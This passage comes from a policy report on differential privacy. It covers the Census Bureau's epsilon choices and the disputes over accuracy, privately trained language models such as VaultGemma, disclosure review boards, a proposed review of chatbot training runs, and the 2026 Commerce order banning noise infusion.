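The critics' figures need correcting. Muralidhar and Ruggles give the epsilon of the redistricting tables as 19.41 in their text and 19.61 in a table. The Census Bureau (2021) announced 19.61, so 19.41 appears to be a slip. Muralidhar and Ruggles also list a sequence of epsilon values that starts at 4.2 and ends at 39.91, which they treat as the final value for data about people. According to the National Academies, 39.91 was the value for a trial version and also covered housing data. The final total was higher than the critics thought, which strengthens their complaint.

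The bureau added the ρ values, not the ε values, so the last row is not the sum of the earlier ones. The final tables used a ρ of 2.63 for redistricting and 12.66 for the detailed file, which add up to about 15.3. The formula above converts this total to an ε of 53.

Even an epsilon of 19.61 allows a factor of more than 300 million. Muralidhar and Ruggles quote Dwork as thinking of epsilon as a number like 0.01 or 0.1, or at most about 1.1. They also quote Frank McSherry, another of the method's inventors, who called an epsilon of 14 per day in an Apple product "relatively pointless".

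### Accuracy complaints and the bureau's answers

Users complained most about small places and small groups. In 2021, Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the April trial version systematically undercounted people in racially or politically mixed voting precincts. Such errors could leave districts with unequal populations. A rural demographer told the National Academies that in many of the most rural counties, a trial version changed the number of Black, Hispanic or Native American residents by 10 per cent or more. Planners in northern Virginia judged the redistricting file's household sizes unusable for 503 of their 1,415 traffic zones. In Tennessee, which shares sales tax among its towns by population, each resident was worth about $115 to a town, so an error of 25 people could cost a small town nearly $2,900.

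The adjustment causes some of these errors. A true count of zero can't become negative, so it can only stay the same or rise. The totals for the larger area are fixed, so when a zero rises, other counts have to fall. The National Academies report that this tends to make small populations look bigger and some large ones look smaller.

The Census Bureau replied to some of the complaints and acted on others. Its newsletter *New DAS Phase* explained that it had deliberately kept the privacy budget nearly fixed in the trials up to November 2020, so that any improvement would reflect better adjustment and not weaker protection. In 2021 it used most of the extra budget for population totals and for race and ethnicity in areas larger than a block. It also changed the hierarchy of areas to improve the figures for tribal lands. According to its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*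 (2021), it altered the adjustment step to address differences between diverse and less diverse areas.

The Census Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect block counts. When users complained again in 2022 that the tables for people and housing did not match, the Bureau described the inconsistencies as an intentional result of protecting confidentiality, though it reduced their number. It also published its code and the noisy counts from before adjustment, so that researchers can calculate margins of error. Researchers could never do this for swapping, because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

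Abowd and Hawes defend the new system's accuracy. On 2010 data, its average error in a small town's total population was about 1.5 people. They also compared it with a heavier version of swapping, which was less accurate and less protective at the settings they tested. In an average county, the number of children was off by 256 after swapping and by 10 under the new system. A simulated attacker with perfect outside data matched 75 per cent of people after swapping and 44 per cent under the new system.

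The National Academies were less satisfied, finding that the new system substantially delayed publication, considerably reduced the available data and damaged the quality of some of it. Before the 2026 order banned this kind of noise, the bureau had nevertheless decided to use it for block populations in 2030.

### Training a language model privately

In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient, the small change to the parameters that would most improve the model's prediction of an example, for each example in a batch. It then averages these gradients and applies the result. Private training adds three steps.

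The first is clipping. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shortens it to C. An unpredictable surname such as "Pruitt" tends to produce a large gradient, and clipping caps its effect. The software then adds bell-curve noise to the sum:

update = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length and B is the number of examples in the batch. Large batches help because the noise stays the same size while the useful signal grows. Finally, an accounting program tracks the total privacy loss over the thousands of updates.

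*VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest openly released model trained this way from the start. The model has one billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 1,024. Each batch averaged 518,000 sequences, so each sequence would appear in about four of the 100,000 batches, and an attacker could not know which. The finished model has an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence.

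Google tested its private model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it wrote the next 50. Google found none, whereas every ordinary Gemma model it compared showed some. But the private model was much less capable.

| Test (per cent correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
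| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma paper concludes that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. The paper compares models of similar size, so its results do not show how a much larger private model would perform.

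A chatbot company could avoid much of this cost by training a model on web text in the ordinary way and using private training only for the conversations. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what a model already knew. The VaultGemma team warns that a model trained this way still exposes its earlier training data, so calling it private would mislead the people whose web pages it learned from.

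Private training can, however, make a model worse at learning new material. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on recent Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same subjects. On AI topics, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9 per cent without fine-tuning, so training at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain. The model made false statements about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. The noise added during training seems to cause this by spreading probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

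### One person, many chats

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence, which may be only part of a document. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. Each sequence has an epsilon of 2, and epsilons add, so a document that fits in one sequence and appears seven times has an epsilon of 14. If a company trained on chats in the same way, a conversation of 5,000 tokens would fill about five sequences and have an epsilon of 10, which could raise a 1 per cent suspicion about that conversation to 99.6 per cent.

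Protecting whole conversations is better but still leaves frequent users exposed. Someone with 200 chats, each protected at ε = 2, has a combined ε of 400 under simple addition. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where conversations serve as prompts. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and warns that its guarantee protects one prompt and weakens as a person contributes more. The guarantee also covers only the finished parameters, so a company would have to keep secret the measurements its engineers use to monitor training.

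*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Lynn Chua and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to protect everything a user has written. A company can limit how many examples it takes from each person and make the guarantee for each example strong enough that the person's total privacy loss stays low. Or it can combine each user's gradients in a batch and clip them as one, so that 200 chats can count no more than a single chat. Later in 2024, Zachary Charles and colleagues reported that the second approach generally worked better when a user's examples were varied, and did especially well when the guarantee had to be strong. They tested models with hundreds of millions of parameters on data from hundreds of thousands of users, far fewer of each than a commercial chatbot has.

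Google's phone keyboard already has a guarantee that covers all of a user's training data. Zheng Xu and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google had deployed more than 20 small models that predict the next word on the keyboard, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. By the formula above, that range corresponds to an epsilon between about 4.5 and 16. Predicting the next word is much easier than answering questions, and millions of phones supply examples of it.

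Both methods require knowing which chats belong to the same person. Someone with two accounts would count as two people, and a family sharing an account would count as one.

Protecting the user does not fully protect the people they write about, as Brown and colleagues argued with their example of a secret that several users share. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, accepts this limit. In *It's My Data Too* (2025), Arun Ganesh and colleagues proposed that each example could belong to several people, and that the developer should limit how many examples it uses from each person. That works for emails, which list the sender and recipients. To apply it to chats, a company would have to work out that "my sister, Joan", "Joanie" and "my wife" are the same woman, and keep a register of everyone its users mention, which would itself be a serious privacy risk.

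### Why rare examples lose most

Private training limits what a model learns from rare facts as well as from secrets. Joan Pruitt's surgery and an unusual reaction between two drugs both appear in only a few conversations, and both produce large gradients that clipping shortens. If five users mention the drug reaction, their combined effect is at most five times the clipping limit, and noise can easily hide it. The signal from five million users asking how to write a spreadsheet formula is far larger than the noise.

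Ramesh and colleagues measured this with invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country. They trained GPT-2 on the facts for 15 rounds, repeating some up to 60 times per round. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per round. At an epsilon of 30 it needed 60 repetitions per round, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those it had seen a total of 900 times. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency and a small, old model, so the thresholds would probably differ for a company with far more data.

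The loss therefore falls on the examples a company most wants, such as thumbs-down chats about rare diseases, minority languages or obscure software. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that private training reduces accuracy most for groups that are poorly represented in the data. The 2020 tables lost accuracy for rural counties for the same reason.

A company could partly make up for this by hiring doctors or programmers to write examples on the subjects its model handles badly. It would then use private training on chats to learn what large numbers of users want, such as shorter answers or fewer needless warnings. These preferences appear in so many conversations that the noise should do little to obscure them.

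### Synthetic text and usage analysis

A company can also use the privacy budget to produce new text, then train on that text as often as it likes. It can fine-tune a model privately on real chats and have that model write artificial ones. Or it can have a public model write many sample conversations, without training it on the chats. Software counts how many real chats most resemble each sample, and the company adds noise to the counts. The model then writes variations on the samples with the highest noisy counts, and the process repeats.

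In either case the company has to apply the privacy protection only once, because later training uses only the synthetic chats. Staff can also read these chats without seeing anyone's real ones, which private training on the originals does not allow by itself. But *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that most papers on private synthetic text don't specify what unit of data they protect, which suggests that they protect single examples rather than people. Rare cases also disappear, as they do in private training, and a privately fine-tuned model may write false statements into the synthetic chats. A company could check the chats for errors before training on them, but it couldn't tell from them what was missing.

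Usage analysis is an easier problem because the company needs only totals. *Urania* (2025), by Daogao Liu and colleagues at Google, describes a private alternative to Anthropic's Clio. The system uses a private method to group similar conversations, extracts keywords from each conversation, and adds noise to the keyword counts for each group. A language model then writes a summary from the common keywords without seeing the conversations. The fake accounts that defeated Clio's thresholds in tests would not help much against Urania, since its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other record. However, keywords convey less than a summary written from the chats themselves.

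### Does a large epsilon still protect anyone?

The simulated attack did much worse against the 2020 census system than against the 2010 tables, even though the system's total epsilon of 53 allows a factor of about 10²³, which by itself guarantees almost nothing. This is partly because of how the bureau divided the privacy budget. In the detailed tables about people, blocks received a ρ of only 0.011 out of 4.96. If an attacker knows everything about a man except which block he lives in within a small group of blocks, only the block counts can help, and their ρ converts to an epsilon of about 1. The other files add to this, but a person's exact block remains much better protected than the total implies.

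A company training a language model can't divide its privacy budget this way, because the noise covers the whole gradient. It can't, for example, allocate budget to grammar and none to surnames.

A model with a large epsilon may also leak less than the formula allows because the accounting assumes that an attacker sees every training update and knows all the other examples, while a chatbot's user sees only the finished model's replies. Milad Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2021. Attackers with all the powers the theory assumes came close to the limit, but more realistic ones fell well short. The experiment with invented facts also suggests this, since even at an epsilon of 1,311, GPT-2 could not recall facts it had seen once per round, though it recalled them easily without noise. However, failing to recall a fact is weaker evidence than surviving a determined attack.

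Training with a large epsilon can therefore still protect people usefully, but only testing can show that it does, as with filtering or rewriting. The National Academies similarly observe that the protection people actually get in the census at such high values is harder to know. A company that trained at an epsilon of 20 for each user could reasonably report that its attacks had failed, including attacks on users with unusual conversations, but it could not tell those users that they are mathematically protected from attacks nobody has tried.

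## Can internal review protect users, and who decides how much risk to accept?

If a company relies on tests instead of a mathematical limit, someone has to review the results and decide whether to release the model. The Census Bureau has had a committee to make this kind of decision since 1981. The Bureau added most of the committee's current powers after specific mistakes or disputes.

### How review grew at the Census Bureau

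The first committee, the Microdata Review Panel, had about seven members, who met monthly to check files of individual records before release. Nobody outside the divisions that produced the tables reviewed them. McKenna, who chaired the panel's successor from 2002 to 2016, found almost no documents about the panel and relied on colleagues' memories.

In the early 1990s a panel member discovered that the census division was about to publish tables for small areas that combined six characteristics. Many cells in such tables hold one person, so each of those cells is in effect a record of six facts about that person. The panel wanted to review the tables as microdata, but the census division objected that the panel had no authority over them. The bureau's executives reduced the number of characteristics, but it was clear that the dispute would recur. In 1995 the bureau replaced the panel with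 the Disclosure Review Board, which must clear every data product.

In Scheuren, Hoy and colleagues' *Panel on Disclosure Review Boards of Federal Agencies* (2000), the Board's first chair describes how it worked. It had nine voting members. The chair, a policy official and the bureau's main disclosure researcher were permanent, and the other six rotated in from the divisions that produced the data. The Board met for an hour a week and handled about two requests each time. Applicants sent a memo, the questionnaire, an outline of the tables and a completed checklist of likely problems, and sometimes argued their case in person. Members decided by consensus, and if one objected strongly, they kept looking for a solution. An applicant who lost could appeal to five senior executives, four of whom oversaw the programmes that produced the data.

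So the people who wanted to publish held two thirds of the seats and most of the votes on appeal. McKenna argues that they belong on the Board because only they know how each survey samples and edits its data. The National Center for Health Statistics, another federal agency, kept such people further from the decision. Staff presented their file to its board and answered questions. The board then met in closed session and advised one confidentiality officer, who made the final decision.

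The census Board could still refuse its colleagues. After the 1996 welfare reform, the bureau ran a survey with a separate questionnaire asking household members aged 12 to 17 about sex, alcohol and drugs, and interviewers promised them confidentiality. Staff proposed to publish one file about the households and another about the teenagers, but the two shared enough variables that anyone could link them. Parents could have found their own household in the first file and then read their child's answers in the second. The Board refused and took the dispute to the executives, and the bureau then made the teenagers' file available only in its secure research centres.

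In the other case, the disclosure happened in an interview, not a publication. In 1997 a household survey interviewer spoke to a man whose wife had answered for the family in earlier rounds. To save him time, the interviewer followed the usual practice of reminding him of her answers, which included a previous marriage she had never told him about. The bureau changed its interviewing policy and now warns households that it cannot protect members' answers from one another. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could make the same mistake on a couple's shared account, and a board that checked only models and datasets would not catch it.

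Disputes of this kind led the bureau in 2001 to create the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which sets privacy policy and oversees the Board. The last addition was disclosure avoidance officers, whom the bureau recruited from 2011 in each division that releases data. They were a response to the 2010 programming error, when the Board had made a sound decision but nobody had the job of checking that the programmer carried it out. The officers check products before and after the Board's decision. Some can clear routine tables themselves, but only the Board can clear microdata.

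The bureau's staff also began to attack their own files before release. Summer interns tried in the early 1990s and found nothing of substance. Later studies identified risky combinations of variables, which staff then altered or dropped, but the bureau keeps the results confidential. The bureau still published the 2010 census tables, although the committee that approved them knew about the problem of very small blocks. Reviewers can approve a product despite a known weakness if fixing it would mean missing a deadline.

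### One request, from memo to release

Outside researchers can use the bureau's confidential records at Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), secure facilities mostly at universities. According to the Congressional Research Service, an application should take 24 weeks, or longer if a state or another organisation also has to agree.

Suppose an economist is studying whether small dental practices lose staff when insurance premiums rise, and her data include Hallam Dental, the employer in the BRCA1 conversation. She has an approved project, has sworn the bureau's oath and has finished her analysis. She now wants to take a table of results home. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the handbook for researchers, describes what happens next.

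Until the bureau clears the results, she can't discuss them outside the centre, even with her co-author. If he works at another centre, they may talk on the laboratory's telephone, but the line is not secure. The handbook suggests that both open the same document and refer to a figure by its position, such as column 2, row 5, without reading it aloud.

She writes a memo describing the request and files it with the results, the programs that produced them and the supporting counts. She reports how many people, households or firms are in each sample behind an estimate, including implicit samples, which a reader could derive by subtraction. For example, if she published totals for all practices and for those with more than six staff, a reader could work out the total for the smallest practices, including Hallam Dental.

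She then rounds each result to no more than four significant figures, so 12,347 becomes 12,350, and runs a program that checks for any she has missed. She also updates a tracking sheet, which adds up the estimates her project has taken from each sample across all its requests. The handbook explains that the risk of a reconstruction attack rises considerably as more results come out of the same records. The centres therefore discourage requests for interim results that the researcher doesn't intend to publish, since releasing them could also limit what she can take out later.

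The centre's administrator checks the folder and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who usually makes the final decision. The officer must send the request to the Board if, for example, it contains too many estimates or very small cells. In that case, the economist has to explain in plain language why she needs the output. She should allow at least eight weeks for an ordinary request, and reviewers won't speed it up for a conference. Clearance takes about a week if she only needs to tell colleagues an effect's sign and whether it is statistically significant.

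She receives an approval number with the cleared files and must print it in any paper that uses them. If someone later finds a problem in the paper, the bureau can trace the problem to a particular request.

The researcher's programs get a quicker check, because they aren't allowed to contain any data. A line of code that selects people with incomes above 100,000 usually passes, but one that selects incomes above 104,326 fails, because she probably chose that figure after looking at the records. A county code can also fail, because for many surveys the law protects even the fact that a county was in the sample.

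### Rules for releasing trained models

A trained model does not fit this procedure, because it has no cells to count and rounding its parameters would do little to hide what it has memorised. The closest thing to a set of rules comes from Britain, where secure facilities for health records and other sensitive data are called trusted research environments. In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a publicly funded project led from the University of Dundee, drafted recommendations for facilities whose researchers want to take models out.

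Much of the risk depends on the kind of model. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by comparing them with patients it has stored, so anyone who receives the model also receives those patients' records. Other models are safe or unsafe depending on their settings. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and if it keeps dividing them until a branch contains a single patient, the tree reveals that patient's outcome. Requiring at least ten patients in every final branch would apply the statisticians' minimum cell size to a model.

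The recommendations call for much of the work to be done before training. A researcher who plans to export a model should tell the facility at the start, so that staff can set conditions in time. Staff also need to know exactly which records went into training, because a membership inference test requires examples from inside and outside the training set. If a model is too risky to release, the facility can keep it and let outsiders query it under supervision.

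A second project, SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), followed in 2023. Its software compares each result with the facility's rules as the researcher works and flags those that break them. The researcher can ask for an exception and give a reason. A member of staff then sees the results, flags and reasons, and decides. The project's team called the software "an extra pair of eyes" for the staff. A companion package, SACRO-ML, runs simulated attacks on trained models.

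These tools suit models that a researcher trains on a table of patients, often in minutes. Staff can train a second model without a given patient and compare the two, which is impractical for a large chatbot. AI companies could more easily copy the requirement to declare a model in advance. Once a company has spent millions of dollars on a training run, its reviewers will find it hard to reject the model.

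### A hypothetical review of a training run

No chatbot company is known to review training on users' conversations in this way. The hypothetical design below combines the American and British procedures.

| At a research data centre | For a training run on chats |
|---|---|
| An approved project | One stated purpose, such as clearer explanations of medical tests |
| Counts of people or firms behind each estimate | Counts of users (not chats), and the largest share that comes from one user |
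| Rounded results | Rounded probabilities, or none, for outside developers who query the model |
| A running tally for each sample | A ledger of every model, filter and usage report that the company has made from the same chats |
| Programs that contain no data | Training code with no quotations from chats |
| An approval number in the paper | An approval number in the model's published documentation |

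Suppose a team wants to train on 300,000 health conversations that users marked with a thumbs down. It would first submit the purpose, the counts, a description of its filters and the results of attacks on a small model trained on the same chats. A disclosure officer from outside the team would check a sample of the filtered text. If the officer found that the filter had removed Joan Pruitt's name but left in mentions of her operation and her sister's six-person employer, the team would have to change the filter and submit again. A second check would test the finished model before release.

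The officer could approve a run that closely resembled an earlier one. A run that used a new kind of data or conversations with children would go to a board. So would a plan to publish the model's parameters, because the company could not take a published model back. The board would need engineers who understand the data, as the Census Bureau's does, but they should not hold most of the votes. At least one member should come from outside the company, on a fixed term that executives could not cut short. Executives might keep the power to overrule the board, but only in writing, and the company would publish how many times they did so.

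The log would record which chats entered the training run, which version of the filter the team used, what the tests found, who approved the run and who objected. It should identify chats by number and leave out their text, because including the text would create another copy of the conversations to protect. The company could also use the list to check whether a conversation that a user deleted had already gone into a model.

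Eight weeks for such a review would be a long delay for a company that releases a new model every few months. The company might shorten the delay by following the bureau, whose officers now make most decisions about research output and leave only the difficult ones to the Board.

### What binds an agency and what binds a company

The Board's refusals carry weight partly because Title 13 leaves the bureau little choice. The law bans non-statistical uses, makes disclosure a crime, and shields respondents' answers from courts and other agencies. The bureau's data are exempt from freedom of information requests, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* that local governments challenging the 1980 count could not obtain even the bureau's address records. OpenAI had no comparable protection when a court ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations.

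The Board also controls the release of information other than statistics. In 2021 the bureau released 988 pages of internal records to a group that had sued it, after the Board removed parts of them. *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (Abowd, 2021) explained to the court why those removals should stand.

The ban on other uses probably matters more than the threat of prison, which Desai and colleagues thought had little force. The bureau can't use census answers for advertising or to train a commercial product unless Congress permits it. A chatbot company can change its own terms, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it ended its opt-in policy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies in 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. That warning restricts how companies make such changes but still allows them. European law is stricter, because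 a company needs a lawful basis for each purpose and risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Even in Europe, the company normally bears the penalty, while an employee who mishandles a chat usually risks losing their job.

A regulator imposed what appears to be the most detailed internal review at any of these companies. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook, now Meta, five billion dollars over its handling of users' data. It also ordered the company to do a privacy review of every new or changed product before launch and to document its decisions. An outside assessor checks the programme, a committee of independent directors oversees it, and the chief executive must certify compliance. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the assessor had found gaps and that Meta had not fully complied, which Meta disputed. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk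 reviews. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and leave new and complicated ones to people.

This resembles the bureau's system on paper, but Meta does not publish the reviews or the number of products the reviews have stopped. European law also requires companies to write an impact assessment before they process personal data in a high-risk way, but it does not require them to publish it. Anthropic has disclosed more about its usage statistics, including an audit of 5,000 conversations and an invitation to outside researchers to attack the published clusters, but those checks do not cover training. No chatbot company appears to have described a committee that can stop a training run to protect the people in its chats.

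### Wartime uses of the census

A review board can restrain colleagues who are careless or in a hurry, but it can do far less when the government or a company's owner wants the data for another purpose.

Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began publishing counts of Japanese Americans from the 1940 census. Early in 1942 it lent the Army a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help on the West Coast. The Army used detailed census tables, which in some cities gave counts by block, to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from their homes to camps. The tables named nobody, and a modern disclosure board could well approve similar ones if the counts were large enough, because learning that 40 Japanese Americans live on a block doesn't reveal any one person's answers. Disclosure control protects individuals, but the harm here came from information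 about a group.

Individuals lost their protection too. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the government to use census answers for the war. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson reported in 2007 that the Treasury had asked in August 1943 for details of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, supplied 79 names about a week later. The wartime powers lapsed in 1947, and in 2000 the bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for the bureau's part in the internment.

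The question came up again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the bureau prepared tables of people of Arab ancestry, by city and by zip code, for agencies that became part of the Department of Homeland Security. It used data it had already published. When the requests became public in 2004, the bureau began to require senior approval before staff prepare such tables for law enforcement or intelligence agencies. This kind of review covers who wants the data and why, which tests of cell sizes don't.

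Noise in a published table would not have protected the 79 people, because the Commerce Department took their details from the original returns. Private training would likewise leave a company's stored chats untouched. A government that wanted to know who had asked a chatbot about abortion or asylum would demand those chats. A company that keeps them for five years would have five years of them to hand over, so deleting them would protect users better than any review board.

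### The 2026 order and its aftermath

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26, under which any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with department policies. The order makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective". It also requires the directors of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to evaluate, with the department's lawyers, which laws apply to each product before publishing it. The order cannot override a statute, so Title 13 still applies in full. It gives no reason for the ban on noise.

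In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the Census Bureau acknowledges concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. At a conference in Boston on August 2, its leaders added that the methods were hard to explain to the public. According to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), the acting director, George Cook, said the bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". Users can also see where an agency has withheld a figure or merged two groups, but they cannot tell which figures it has altered.

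In the earlier table of BRCA1 carriers, the southern district had 7 carriers aged 40 to 64 and 14 aged 65 or over. Coarsening would merge them into 21 carriers aged 40 or over, which is exactly right. A health planner who needs the count for the older group would at least know she had to guess, but if she split the total evenly, she would get 10 or 11, which is three or four too low. With noise at ε = 1, the published figure for that group would typically be off by about one. The coarser figure is therefore more accurate as published, but the noisy one may answer the planner's question better.

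Critics object that most of the loss will fall on small places. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, notes that 59 per cent of North Carolina's incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), expects less privacy, less usable data, or both. Dwork and her co-signatories accuse the department of returning to techniques from the early 1970s. Desfontaines points out that the trade-off remains even when the tools used to manage it are taken away.

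Others object to the process. The order took effect the day it was signed, without public comment, and Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls it, as far as its researchers know, unprecedented. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials in Boston offered anecdotes about the harm noise does but no robust research. It also cites leaked plans for the 2030 census that use the order as a reason to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The administration has since proposed dropping those questions, as Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reported. The evidence linking the order to that proposal comes mainly from the leaked documents.

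The Disclosure Review Board, which had spent decades approving noise as a protection, had to put the order into practice. Its rules, updated on July 31, count swapping, differential privacy, other random changes to records, and synthetic data that serves as a product's final protection as noise infusion. Staff may still use synthetic data for other purposes, such as filling in missing answers or testing researchers' code.

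The rules also permit some randomness, which shows that coarsening is hard to define. In probabilistic rounding, an agency might publish a count of 3 as 5 with 60 per cent probability and as 0 with 40 per cent probability. Either figure would be wrong, but the method counts as coarsening because it does not change the underlying records. The rules still exclude it from the 2030 census, and the executive policy committee must approve each use in other products.

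The first visible effect was a delay in publishing results from the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about subjects such as income, education and housing. The one-year estimates usually come out in early September, but on August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask for a solution.

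The one-year estimates came out on October 29. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the bureau had published less. This is a good sign, but the one-year estimates were an easy test because they cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few tables. The five-year estimates, which cover places of every size, normally appear in December, but on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working towards a release in January 2027.

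Those estimates will combine four years of data under the old protections with one year under the new. The first five-year release without any noise should come in 2029. For the 2030 census, the bureau plans to publish trial data in 2027 and make its main decisions in 2028. Bureau leaders warned in Boston that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas.

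### Who should choose the trade-off

Michael Hawes, the bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, defended the order, arguing that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". His reasoning is that statisticians can estimate how accurate a table will be at each level of protection and how often an attacker would succeed, but they cannot calculate how many errors in rural school planning are worth one exposed resident. That depends on how much weight each person's interests deserve. Because the choice helps some people and harms others, it belongs to officials who answer to the public.

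The bureau's record with epsilon supports him. It raised the number mostly in response to complaints from users, and no theorem required any of the values it chose. Hart, who leads the Data Foundation, a non-profit that takes no position on the order, calls epsilon "one of those masked decisions". The bureau's staff had long presented it as a technical setting, although it determined how much risk respondents would bear.

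But this argument doesn't justify everything the order does. A department that wanted to set the balance could limit how far a county's figures may be off and how often a simulated attack may succeed. Staff could then look for the method that met both limits with the most detail. The order instead rules out a class of methods regardless of their results. At least three speakers in Boston made this objection. They accepted that the department may put accuracy first but insisted that the choice of method belongs to the agency's experts. Hart's own division of labour, in which officials choose the balance and technical staff carry it out, also supports this objection, although he regards the order as clearly a policy decision.

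The policy argument also depends on the public being able to hold officials to account, which is difficult when officials issue a decision without giving reasons or holding a comment period. In Boston, Hart asked how users could give meaningful feedback on the next steps. The panel welcomed comments but offered no permanent way to submit them. Congress also limited the officials' choices by settling part of the question in Title 13. Cook maintained that the bureau's interpretation of that law has not changed. If protection stays the same and accuracy comes first, the bureau has to publish less detail.

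AI companies make the same kind of hidden policy decision. An engineer who sets how certain a filter must be before it deletes a name is deciding how many names to leave in the training data in order to keep more useful text. Setting the minimum number of users behind a published statistic, or the number of times a model trains on each chat, also means trading privacy against usefulness. Someone senior at the company should choose these numbers openly and publish them, and engineers should work out the best way to meet them.

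That would make the choice visible without making anyone accountable for it. Voters can, at least in principle, remove a government that mishandles the census. A chatbot's users can leave, but Joan never signed up, so her minimum protection has to come from a law or a regulator, just as Title 13 sets a minimum for the bureau's respondents.

Companies could also make promises that are harder to withdraw. One group of the bureau's products, on jobs and earnings, depends on unemployment insurance records that states supply voluntarily. About a dozen states had written noise infusion into their agreements with the bureau, which will keep using noise infusion in those products until it renegotiates. The Commerce Department could overrule the bureau's statisticians in a day, but it could not override a contract with another party that way. Similarly, a company would find it much harder to change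 a binding agreement with a hospital, a union or a regulator about how it treats chats than to change its terms of service.
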